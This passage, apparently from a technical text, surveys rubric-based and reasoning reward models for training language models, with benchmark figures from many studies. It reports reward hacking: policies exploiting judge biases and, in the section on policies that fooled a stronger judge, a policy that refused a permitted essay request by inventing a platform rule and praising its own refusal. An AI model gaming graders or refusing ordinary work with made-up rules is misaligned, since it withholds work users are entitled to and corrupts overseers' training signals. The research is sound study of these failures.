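*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the source of Gupta and Joshi's example of a checklist judge that did poorly on a benchmark but well in training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. For each request, it first read several answers of varying quality, then listed the ways an answer could fail. Policies trained with these checklists did better on most tests than policies trained with checklists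 based on the request alone.

The same model then rated two answers to each request from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, and the researchers averaged 25 ratings per item. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as the number of times a letter appears, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

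The table compares the result with training on pairs chosen by a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Checklists | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints a program can check) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench (listed requirements) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard (comparison of whole answers) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
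| AlpacaEval (comparison of whole answers) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

On RewardBench, the Skywork reward model picked the better answer in 98.1% of the reasoning pairs and 93.0% of the safety pairs, compared with 88.5% and 71.4% for the checklists. But only the checklists improved the policy on all five tests. The paper's title is still too strong, since the reward model beat the checklists on two tests, one of them by a wide margin. Each method did best on tests that resemble it. The checklists did best where the test checks a list of requirements, and the reward model did best where a judge compares whole answers.

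Specific questions can make a judge detect failures it otherwise misses. Without a checklist, one judge gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and to a jumble of words in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the jumble 0.

This experiment was a mild test of safety, because the policy learned from a fixed set of answers written before training and never received scores for new ones. It therefore had little opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's errors. Even so, policies in early runs sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then added to every checklist an item that required a direct response without off-topic material.

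### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A rubric reward can go wrong in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, which is a judging error. Or the rubric may omit something important, which is a specification error. In that case, even perfect judging can reward the worse answer.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured judging errors on instructions with criteria that people had written or checked. Four strong models judged each answer against its whole list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the disputed criteria one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models reviewed the arguments about the rest, and the criteria on which both reached the same verdict became the hard set.

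| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easy set | J, easy set | Balanced accuracy, hard set | J, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.2% | 0.30 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.69 | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 0.79 | 75.9% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 83.0% | 0.66 |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models used to decide the labels. People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample, so some labels are wrong too. Judges are more accurate on ordinary criteria than on these two sets, which contain only criteria that were disputed at first. Pan and colleagues also found that judges did better when they considered one criterion at a time and reasoned before deciding. Judging criteria separately requires more calls to the judge, such as eight per answer for a rubric with eight criteria.

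In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of error in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided a more trusted verdict on each criterion but was not used in training.

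The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the criteria for the untrained policy's medical answers, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1%. If the policy met about 30% of the criteria, the judges' J values were roughly 0.63 and 0.82. Random errors at either level would only have slowed learning.

The weak judge's errors were systematic. At regular intervals during training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The medical policy trained with the weak judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step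 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out.
- In 29%, the answer covered a related point or the general topic instead of the specific claim.

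The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate items should prevent some of the mistakes, although the study didn't test this.

The specification errors appeared when the panel of three models judged whole answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

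The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Longer answers meet more of the inclusion criteria, and the trained policy's answers did become longer, with more false claims. This imbalance may be hard to correct, because listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

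A better judge reduced this damage but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Some of the remaining loss may come from the strong judge's errors rather than from the rubrics. The panel's ratings of whole answers may also be wrong, because the panel consists of language models. But such judges usually favor long answers, which makes this panel's preference for the shorter ones more convincing.

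A panel of three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns what good answers contain. In all four runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they could not be used to detect the peak.

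### How soon a policy finds a judge's bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, one of instructions and one of medical conversations from HealthBench. The policy received the rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if its answer had a chosen feature.

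They dated the start of exploitation to the step by which the rewards with and without the bonus had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means successful answers had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Dataset | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
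|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Specific words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Specific words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| A set format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Praise for the answer itself | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Praise for the answer itself | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Phrases of blessing | Instructions | Never | – |
| A set format | Medical | Never | – |

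Features that accompanied good answers spread early. This fits the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which phrases found in correct solutions spread along with those solutions. Short tests can miss the features that spread late. A developer who stopped a trial run at step 400 would have concluded that the policy does not exploit the bias toward self-praise. After the full medical run, that policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

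Six cases from one small model can't establish general timings, and a bonus of half a point is probably larger than most natural biases. Smaller bonuses delayed exploitation, but the features kept roughly the same order.

The same study tested whether an AI agent could use the training records to find when exploitation began, without knowing about the bonus. The best agent detected exploitation in all six runs by comparing answers from early and late in training, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. A monitor that examined each training step separately missed the exploitation in three of the runs.

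### Rubrics that preferred AI writing to expert writing

Errors in what a rubric specifies can reverse its ranking of experts and models. In an experiment Meta published in September 2026, researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), language models acting as judges preferred the AI-written section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the AI-written section scored higher every time. The judges saw the sections in both orders, and the writing models had to stay within about 15% of the original's length, so neither position nor length explains the result.

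Meta's researchers found that the rubrics rewarded breadth and penalized experts for things they had left out on purpose. An introduction that summarizes the whole paper meets more criteria than one that only introduces it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the same imbalance in medicine.

To fix this, the researchers revise the instructions for writing rubrics. They collect passages by experts, have a model write alternatives, and adjust the instructions until the resulting rubrics score the experts' passages above the model's. On held-out papers, human sections initially scored an average of 4.2 points below AI sections, and after seven rounds they scored 2.76 points above them. The researchers then train the policy on the new rubrics, look for weaknesses in its writing, and repeat.

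After two rounds of training, Qwen3.5-27B's paper sections scored 9.60 on the least favorable of three learned rubrics, on a scale where human writing counts as 10. Its Wikipedia articles improved only from 2.7 to 4.0.

Human readers preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 comparisons of paper sections and 19 of 20 comparisons of stories. The paper sections were rated by researchers reading sections for their own papers. Winning 35 of 38 comparisons is very unlikely to be luck, so the training probably improved the writing. These tests don't show that the model writes as well as the experts, because they didn't compare the two. The revised rubrics could also reward signs of human authorship that have little to do with quality, and the policy would then learn to imitate those signs.

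### Rubrics that adapt to the policy

A fixed rubric is a predictable target for the policy, and its writers can't foresee every weakness the policy will develop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the target less predictable by randomly leaving out some criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training. Neither method finds flaws that appear as the policy changes.

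*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a second model, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic reads an answer and names one likely flaw, such as a false date in a biography. An external validator then checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are swapped.

This amounts to scoring an answer by its worst criterion instead of a weighted average:

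R(answer) = min over all criteria c of R(answer, c)

Each R(answer, c) is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so one failure makes the whole reward 0. In the bicarbonate example, answer A would get 0 if the critic named the dose, however good its arithmetic. Nobody has to list the criteria in advance, but the critic has to find the flaw. If 3 of the 27 claims in a biography are false, checking one claim at random would find a false one only 11% of the time.

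Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, using a validator based on Wikipedia. The critic's method raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9% with 77,000 checks. Checking every claim during training reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks, and training on a reward model reached 72.3%. With the critic's method, the average number of correct claims per biography also rose, from 22.5 to 24.3, so the improvement did not come only from writing fewer claims.

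These results depend on the validator. A validator can check a date against Wikipedia, or run a program to see whether it handles an empty input, as in the study's other experiment. But no comparable source can show whether a critic is right that a research plan overlooks the most promising approach. For that kind of claim, a developer would have to use a judge as the validator, and the policy could then exploit the judge's errors again.

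DR-Rubric, the method of *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead improves the information that goes into the rubric. A model searches for outside evidence about a question before writing the criteria, which can supply some of the facts a reference answer would have provided. Policies with 8 billion parameters became competitive with others of their size after training on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples. In another version, the policy writes its own rubrics, so the criteria change as it learns. These rubrics did at least as well as those supplied with the benchmarks, without help from an outside model. But training became unstable when it continued past the recommended stopping point. A policy that writes its own criteria could also choose ones it already meets, so its reward needs an independent check.

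## Training a reward model to reason before it scores

A grader with a rubric still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, which can require solving part of the problem when there is no reference answer. Researchers have tried to make graders better at this by letting them write out their reasoning, rewarding them when it leads to the right verdict, and combining several verdicts on the same answer. The graders also write their own criteria, so nobody has to prepare anything for each task.

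### How DeepSeek-GRM learned to criticize

DeepSeek-GRM, the generative reward model built by Liu, Wang and colleagues, reads a request and one or more answers. It first writes criteria (which the researchers call principles) for that request and gives each a weight, such as 30% for correctness. It then criticizes the answers and gives each a score from 1 to 10. No program applies the weights, so the model can write sensible criteria and still balance them badly.

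A preliminary test suggested that training a reward model to write good criteria was worthwhile. The base model, Gemma-2-27B, picked the better answer in 59.1% of a set of difficult chat pairs without criteria and in 64.0% with criteria it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with criteria that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict on the same pair. The researchers used the correct labels to select those GPT-4o criteria, so the criteria may have hinted at the answer and inflated the 68.0% figure.

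Training had two stages. In the first, called rejective fine-tuning, an older DeepSeek model wrote three critiques of each set of answers. The researchers discarded every critique whose scores contradicted the label. They also dropped a set as too easy if all three of its critiques matched the label. For some sets, they told the model which answer was best and asked for a critique that agreed. These hinted critiques sometimes skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning problems. Gemma-2-27B was then trained to imitate the remaining 186,000 critiques, along with about a million ordinary instruction-following examples.

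The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the reward model now in the role of the policy. Its reward for a criticism of several answers was

+1 if the answer labeled best received strictly the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

For a single answer, the reward model's score had to match a label of 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The rule for several answers ignores the size of the scores, so scores of 10 and 9 get the same reward as 10 and 1. This rule doesn't teach the model to use one threshold for every question, which a verifier needs. The researchers also had to use a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, because with a weaker one the reward model tended to collapse on some kinds of task.

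The full method had an average accuracy of 69.9 over four benchmark sets, compared with 68.8 for the first stage alone and 67.5 for a version that wrote no criteria. Reinforcement learning without any example criticisms to imitate still reached 68.7, so most of the skill doesn't depend on copying a larger model.

### Adding up several verdicts

DeepSeek-GRM samples k criticisms of the same answers and adds up their scores, so answer i gets

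S_i = S_i1 + S_i2 + … + S_ik

The researchers shuffle the answers between samples so that a preference for the first position cancels out. They also train a second model, the meta reward model, to predict from a criticism whether its scores rank the best answer first. When they use this model as a filter, they total the scores from only the half of the criticisms it rates highest.

Liu, Wang and colleagues give a real example with two programs for computing a number sequence. Program A is wrong because it adds an extra term at every odd position, while program B is correct.

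| Criticism | Program A (wrong) | Program B (correct) | Filter's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| **Total of all three** | **20** | **27** | |
| **Total of the two rated highest** | **12** | **19** | |

According to the first criticism, both programs contain a mistake. This doesn't affect the ranking here because it gives them equal scores. If it had instead given A 10 points and B only 2, A, the wrong program, would win by 22 to 21 even though B scored higher in the other two criticisms. Discarding the first criticism would restore the correct order.

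### What the extra verdicts were worth

The next table shows the average over all four benchmark sets and the result on one of them, PPE Correctness. Each pair in that set has one right and one wrong answer to a checkable problem, so of the four it comes closest to testing the reward model as a verifier. The scalar model in the last row was trained from the same base model on nearly the same preference data.

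| Grader | Overall | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one verdict | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 votes | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best single vote of 32 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Scalar model | 68.6 | 66.7 |

Voting barely helped on PPE Correctness, where guessing gives 50%. On its programming problems, DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1% with one verdict and 49.9% with 32 votes, whereas the scalar model scored 68.8%. If every critique lacks the necessary knowledge, more votes can't add it. By the earlier conversion, 63.2% corresponds to a J of about 0.19, compared with 0.89 for a typical rule-based verifier in mathematics.

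The filter, itself a scalar model that reads both the answers and the criticism, helped more. When the researchers kept only the criticism it rated highest, PPE Correctness rose to 65.2, close to the scalar model's result. But accuracy on RMB, a set of pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, fell from 70.3 to 65.2, and the scalar model also does badly there, at 57.9. So part of the filter's benefit may come from how it scores the answers themselves. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two designs by having a language model write a rubric-based evaluation of the answers, which a scalar model reads before scoring them.

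DeepSeek-GRM did better at detecting errors in single answers to different questions, a task closer to a verifier's. With eight votes, it rated a sound answer above a flawed one 74.4% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. That corresponds to a J of roughly 0.36.

The researchers name two main limits. Writing critiques is much slower than producing only a score, which hinders large-scale use in reinforcement learning, although the votes can run in parallel. The model is also less accurate than scalar models on verifiable tasks, but the gap mostly closes when it has a reference answer. The researchers didn't train a policy on the model's scores, so the results don't show how easily a policy could exploit it.

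One of the failures printed in the paper raises doubts about the benchmark's labels. A user complained that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. One new answer admitted having no access to current prices and explained where to find them. The other listed "updated real-time prices". DeepSeek-GRM preferred the first, which the benchmark counted as an error. If the second answer made up its prices, as seems likely, DeepSeek-GRM was right, and training on that label would have taught it to reward made-up answers.

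### Reasoning about pairs

DeepSeek-GRM's criticisms are short compared with the reasoning of a model such as DeepSeek-R1. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) takes smaller models that already imitate R1 and trains them as judges. The resulting judge, RRM, reads two answers, reasons at length and names the better one. It receives a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, and its training uses no examples of good judging. Part of the data for the larger version came from questions with known answers, where a rule-based verifier had picked out one right and one wrong answer. The judge could learn from these decisions and then compare answers without being given the correct one.

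The researchers also trained a judge on the same data to answer without reasoning. The two 32-billion-parameter versions can be compared by RewardBench category.

| Category | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| Safety | 90.7% | 89.5% |
| Chat | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| **Overall** | **91.2%** | **90.4%** |

Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code and made the judge worse at chat. It probably helps less when the better answer is a matter of taste. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, it similarly did very well on reasoning tasks but worse than their own models overall.

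RRM's accuracy without a key also varied greatly by subject. With five votes per pair, it picked the right answer 95.4% of the time on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 68.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These accuracies convert to J values of about 0.77 and 0.27. With 32 filtered votes, DeepSeek-GRM scored 70.0% on MATH and 56.9% on GPQA, but RRM had the advantage of a base model trained to reason.

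To reward a whole group of answers, RRM can compare every pair and convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. For sixteen answers, that takes 120 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 15, but it identifies only the best answer. *RRC* (2026) also has reasoning reward models rank the answers during reinforcement learning, on the grounds that these models rank answers better than they score them.

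### Learning from unlabeled answers

Labels are the most expensive part of training such judges. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, reduced the need for them with self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They started with 40,500 pairs that people had labeled with both a preference and a written explanation. They used these to train a separate model to write an argument for the label, given a pair and its label. This model then wrote arguments for a million labeled pairs that had none, and they trained the reward model on those pairs and arguments.

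The reward model then labeled half a million new pairs, the second model wrote arguments for those labels, and training continued on the enlarged set. The researchers repeated this three times. They took a majority vote over several predictions for each pair and discarded labels with low confidence. This filter does not remove wrong labels that have high confidence, and the second model then writes arguments for them.

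Even so, the method worked well on benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative model and 76.0% for a scalar model trained on the same labeled data. In the table below, the Skywork figures come from *CLM-as-a-Judge* and the rest from Wang, Mu and colleagues, so a small gap between figures from different sources means little.

| Reward model or judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
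|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (scalar) | 92.3% | 76.4% |
| GRAM-R², 8B, 16 votes | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| RM-R1, 32B (reasoning) | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| Nemotron-Super, 49B | 82.7% | 77.2% |
| RRM, 32B (reasoning) | 73.1% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 as judge | 72.8% | 78.8% |

The scalar model leads on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a grader, while GRAM-R² leads on JudgeBench, which emphasizes correctness. GRAM-R²'s 81.6% on JudgeBench converts to a J of about 0.48. The comparison includes no general-purpose model newer than May 2025, and current ones may well score higher as judges.

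### A verifier for whole proofs

The closest result to a reward model that can replace a verifier comes from work on mathematical proofs. Rule-based programs cannot check proofs written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a model to check such proofs without a reference proof, then used its scores to train a prover.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a language model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. Provided that the verifier's output had the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's.

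This reward has a loophole. If a proof is flawed, the verifier can earn full marks by giving it a low score and inventing a fault. A prover that tried to repair the invented fault would learn nothing useful. The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's criticisms, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the named faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's new reward was the product

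R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

so a right score backed by an invented fault now earns little or nothing. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without any loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier did the rating, and the verifier had been trained to please it, so this increase is weak evidence by itself.

The prover had to write a proof and then criticize it in the verifier's format. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the self-criticism for 24%. A correct proof with an accurate self-criticism earned 1. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the prover identified its faults, and 0 if the prover claimed it was perfect. Without the reward for self-criticism, the prover tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

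As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labels. The researchers generated many criticisms of each proof and used the meta-verifier to check whether the faults described were real. Each proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed criticisms supported, or a 1 if none were confirmed. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. The researchers say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

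Repeated checking can find subtle flaws. If a verifier has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw each time it checks a proof, 64 independent checks will find it 99.9% of the time. But requiring all 64 checks to approve a proof also causes more correct proofs to be rejected. If each check has a 1% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, a correct proof would pass only 53% of the time, so the method depends on a verifier that rarely reports false flaws. More checks also won't help if they all overlook the same flaw.

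In contests, the system started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 reviews. On unsolved problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own attempts.

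This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because experts judged the work of a policy trained on the reward model's verdicts. If the verifier had consistently rewarded convincing but invalid proofs, the experts would probably have found such errors in the contest proofs. But the policy also relied on a very large search, so the results don't isolate the effect of training. The researchers also didn't train a second prover with a formal proof checker such as Lean for comparison, so they haven't shown that the verifier is as safe to train on as a formal checker.

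### Successors in 2026

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with nearly the same reward, but without the part for self-criticism. During training, the reward rose together with GPT-5.5's grades on 133 other proof problems. The finished system combined this model with two related ones and accepted a proof only if it passed all 16 checks. It officially took part in IMO 2026 and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

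The official grades also provided a test of the verifier. The verifier and a separate jury of models each estimated a score of about 32 points. Their estimates were higher than the official score only because of the two problems that the system failed to solve, where the models gave about 4 points out of 14 and the official graders gave 2. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that model-based graders share. That is plausible, but a two-point difference on two problems is weak evidence, and the verifier didn't mistake either attempt for a full solution.

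*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies similar methods to advanced mathematics. Its verifier trains on a meta-verifier's reward and accepts a proof only if the proof passes eight separate checks. The verifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. If precision and recall for correct proofs are both about 82%, about 18% of the proofs it accepts are wrong. For rule-based verifiers in mathematics, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong, though their task is far easier.

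### Why proofs may be a favorable case

A proof contains nearly all the evidence a grader needs, unlike a research proposal. Competent mathematicians also usually agree on whether a step is valid, so expert labels are reliable.

A critic can also easily point to the line where a proof fails, and one fatal error is enough to reject the whole proof. The second check works because confirming a named fault is easier than finding it. For an essay, a critic might say that the argument is shallow or the tone is wrong. A second model can judge these qualities too, but it has no definite fact to confirm.

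Some other tasks share part of this structure. A checker could confirm that a case cited in a legal brief doesn't support the claim, or that a calculation in a data analysis is wrong. The method seems most likely to work for faults like these. It helps less with the parts of quality that depend on taste or on choosing what to leave out.

### Policies that fooled the stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested reasoning judges on open-ended requests. As in the earlier work on overoptimization, they treated a stronger model's scores as correct. This "gold" judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some directly and others after reasoning. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then went through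 reinforcement learning. Finally, they trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the small judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

On a fixed test, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well. The best reasoning judge scored 89.3 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement, and a larger non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. The policies trained with the two kinds of judge differed much more. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually earned high rewards from that judge while its gold scores fell. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the decline. The gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

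The researchers then read the answers. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, saying that the platform's rules forbade writing text. It added a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the answer a 9. The policy used this strategy in all 100 answers that the researchers inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't stop it.

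The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the section with difficult questions. A policy trained on a pairwise reasoning judge learned different tricks and scored about 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sections, respectively. The other two base models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the result depends partly on which base model is trained.

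These results show that a high score from a stronger judge, or from a second judge, doesn't prove that a policy has improved. They don't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to fool. Policies trained without reasoning judges also exploited their graders, but in ways the gold judge could detect. The small reasoning judges had learned to copy the gold judge, so they may have copied its vulnerability to invented rules. Two further experiments fit this explanation. Reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's written reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, and so did judges that received only rubrics from it. A judge trained on experts' labels, like the proof verifier, might behave differently.

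Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found nearly the opposite in creative writing. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on votes for Reddit stories and predicted them correctly 79% of the time. On a fixed test, smaller judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained on the direct judges reached higher gold ratings. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained on the direct judge reached a peak Elo rating of 961, compared with 803 for the policy trained on the reasoning judge. That gap corresponds to the higher-rated policy winning about 71% of comparisons. The policy trained on the reasoning judge then fell to 501.

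Although the two studies used different tasks and training algorithms, the small judges that did best in each worked like that study's gold judge. The gold judge of Liu, Yu and colleagues reasons before it scores, and the policies it rated highest were trained by judges that had learned to copy its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that answers directly after supervised training on labels, and judges built the same way did best. Each experiment may therefore partly measure how closely the small judge resembles the gold one. Raychev and colleagues caution that their ranking depends on the gold judge, and a limited test with a different one was inconclusive. Neither study had people judge the final answers, so neither shows whether people would prefer policies trained by reasoning judges.

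### The cost of longer grading

More computation per verdict brings diminishing returns. When Liu, Wang and colleagues sampled DeepSeek-GRM's criticisms at random, its overall score rose 2.7 points between one vote and eight, from 67.9 to 70.6, but only another 0.4 points with 32 votes, to 71.0. With the filter, the score was 72.0 for eight votes and 72.8 for 32, so training a filter improved the score more than quadrupling the number of votes.

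Longer reasoning within a verdict can also improve a judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of the same judge that wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. Their agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Policies trained on the version with the shortest reasoning showed the most severe reward hacking.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step. Writing 32 separate critiques of each answer would take more than 16,000 critiques per step. If the reward model could score sixteen answers together, as DeepSeek-GRM's design allows in principle, 32 critiques of each group would take only about 1,000 per step, though each would be longer.

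How much grading adds to training compute depends on the length of the policy's answers. In the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the policy wrote at most 2,048 tokens and the judge up to 4,096. The judge occupied half of the 64 GPUs for about five days. Comparing answers in pairs made training about six times slower still. Nemotron's proofs could run to 131,072 tokens, and its graders used only 64 of 1,088 GPUs. Long grading therefore adds proportionally less compute for proofs and other tasks that require long reasoning than for short essays and everyday requests, where the benefit of reasoning is also less certain.

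## Running reinforcement learning on the reward model

Even a reward model that reasons at length before scoring makes mistakes, and a policy may learn to exploit them. A developer can limit the damage by using program checks wherever they exist, allowing for the reward model's known error rates, updating it as the policy changes, and comparing its scores with a more trusted measure.

### Combining the reward model with rules

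The simplest way to combine a verifier with a reward model is to use each for a different kind of task. *Where and What to Reward?* tested this on training prompts that were half mathematics problems and half chat requests. A Skywork reward model always scored the chat requests. The policy reached 81.0% on MATH-500 when a rule-based verifier scored the mathematics problems and 78.6% when the reward model scored everything, but its AlpacaEval score was lower with the verifier (46.5 compared with 54.0). The researchers trained with PPO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't put each question's rewards on a common scale, so they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's.

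On checkable tasks, adding another grader can correct some of the rule's mistakes. Rules in mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers, so only the rejected answers need rechecking. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were right. They also describe TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that checks only rejected answers. It improved the trained policies by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The hybrid grader of Huang and colleagues, which works the same way, produced a gain of 2.3 points and added 25.7% to training time. The added grader can also accept wrong answers, and TinyV's developers did not report how often it does.

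In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe HERO, a method from Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison in which the reward model can never override the rule-based checker's verdict. They first compared graders on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check by rule. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so its J was 0.68. At its best threshold, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 84.2% of the right answers and 33.5% of the wrong ones, so its J was 0.51.

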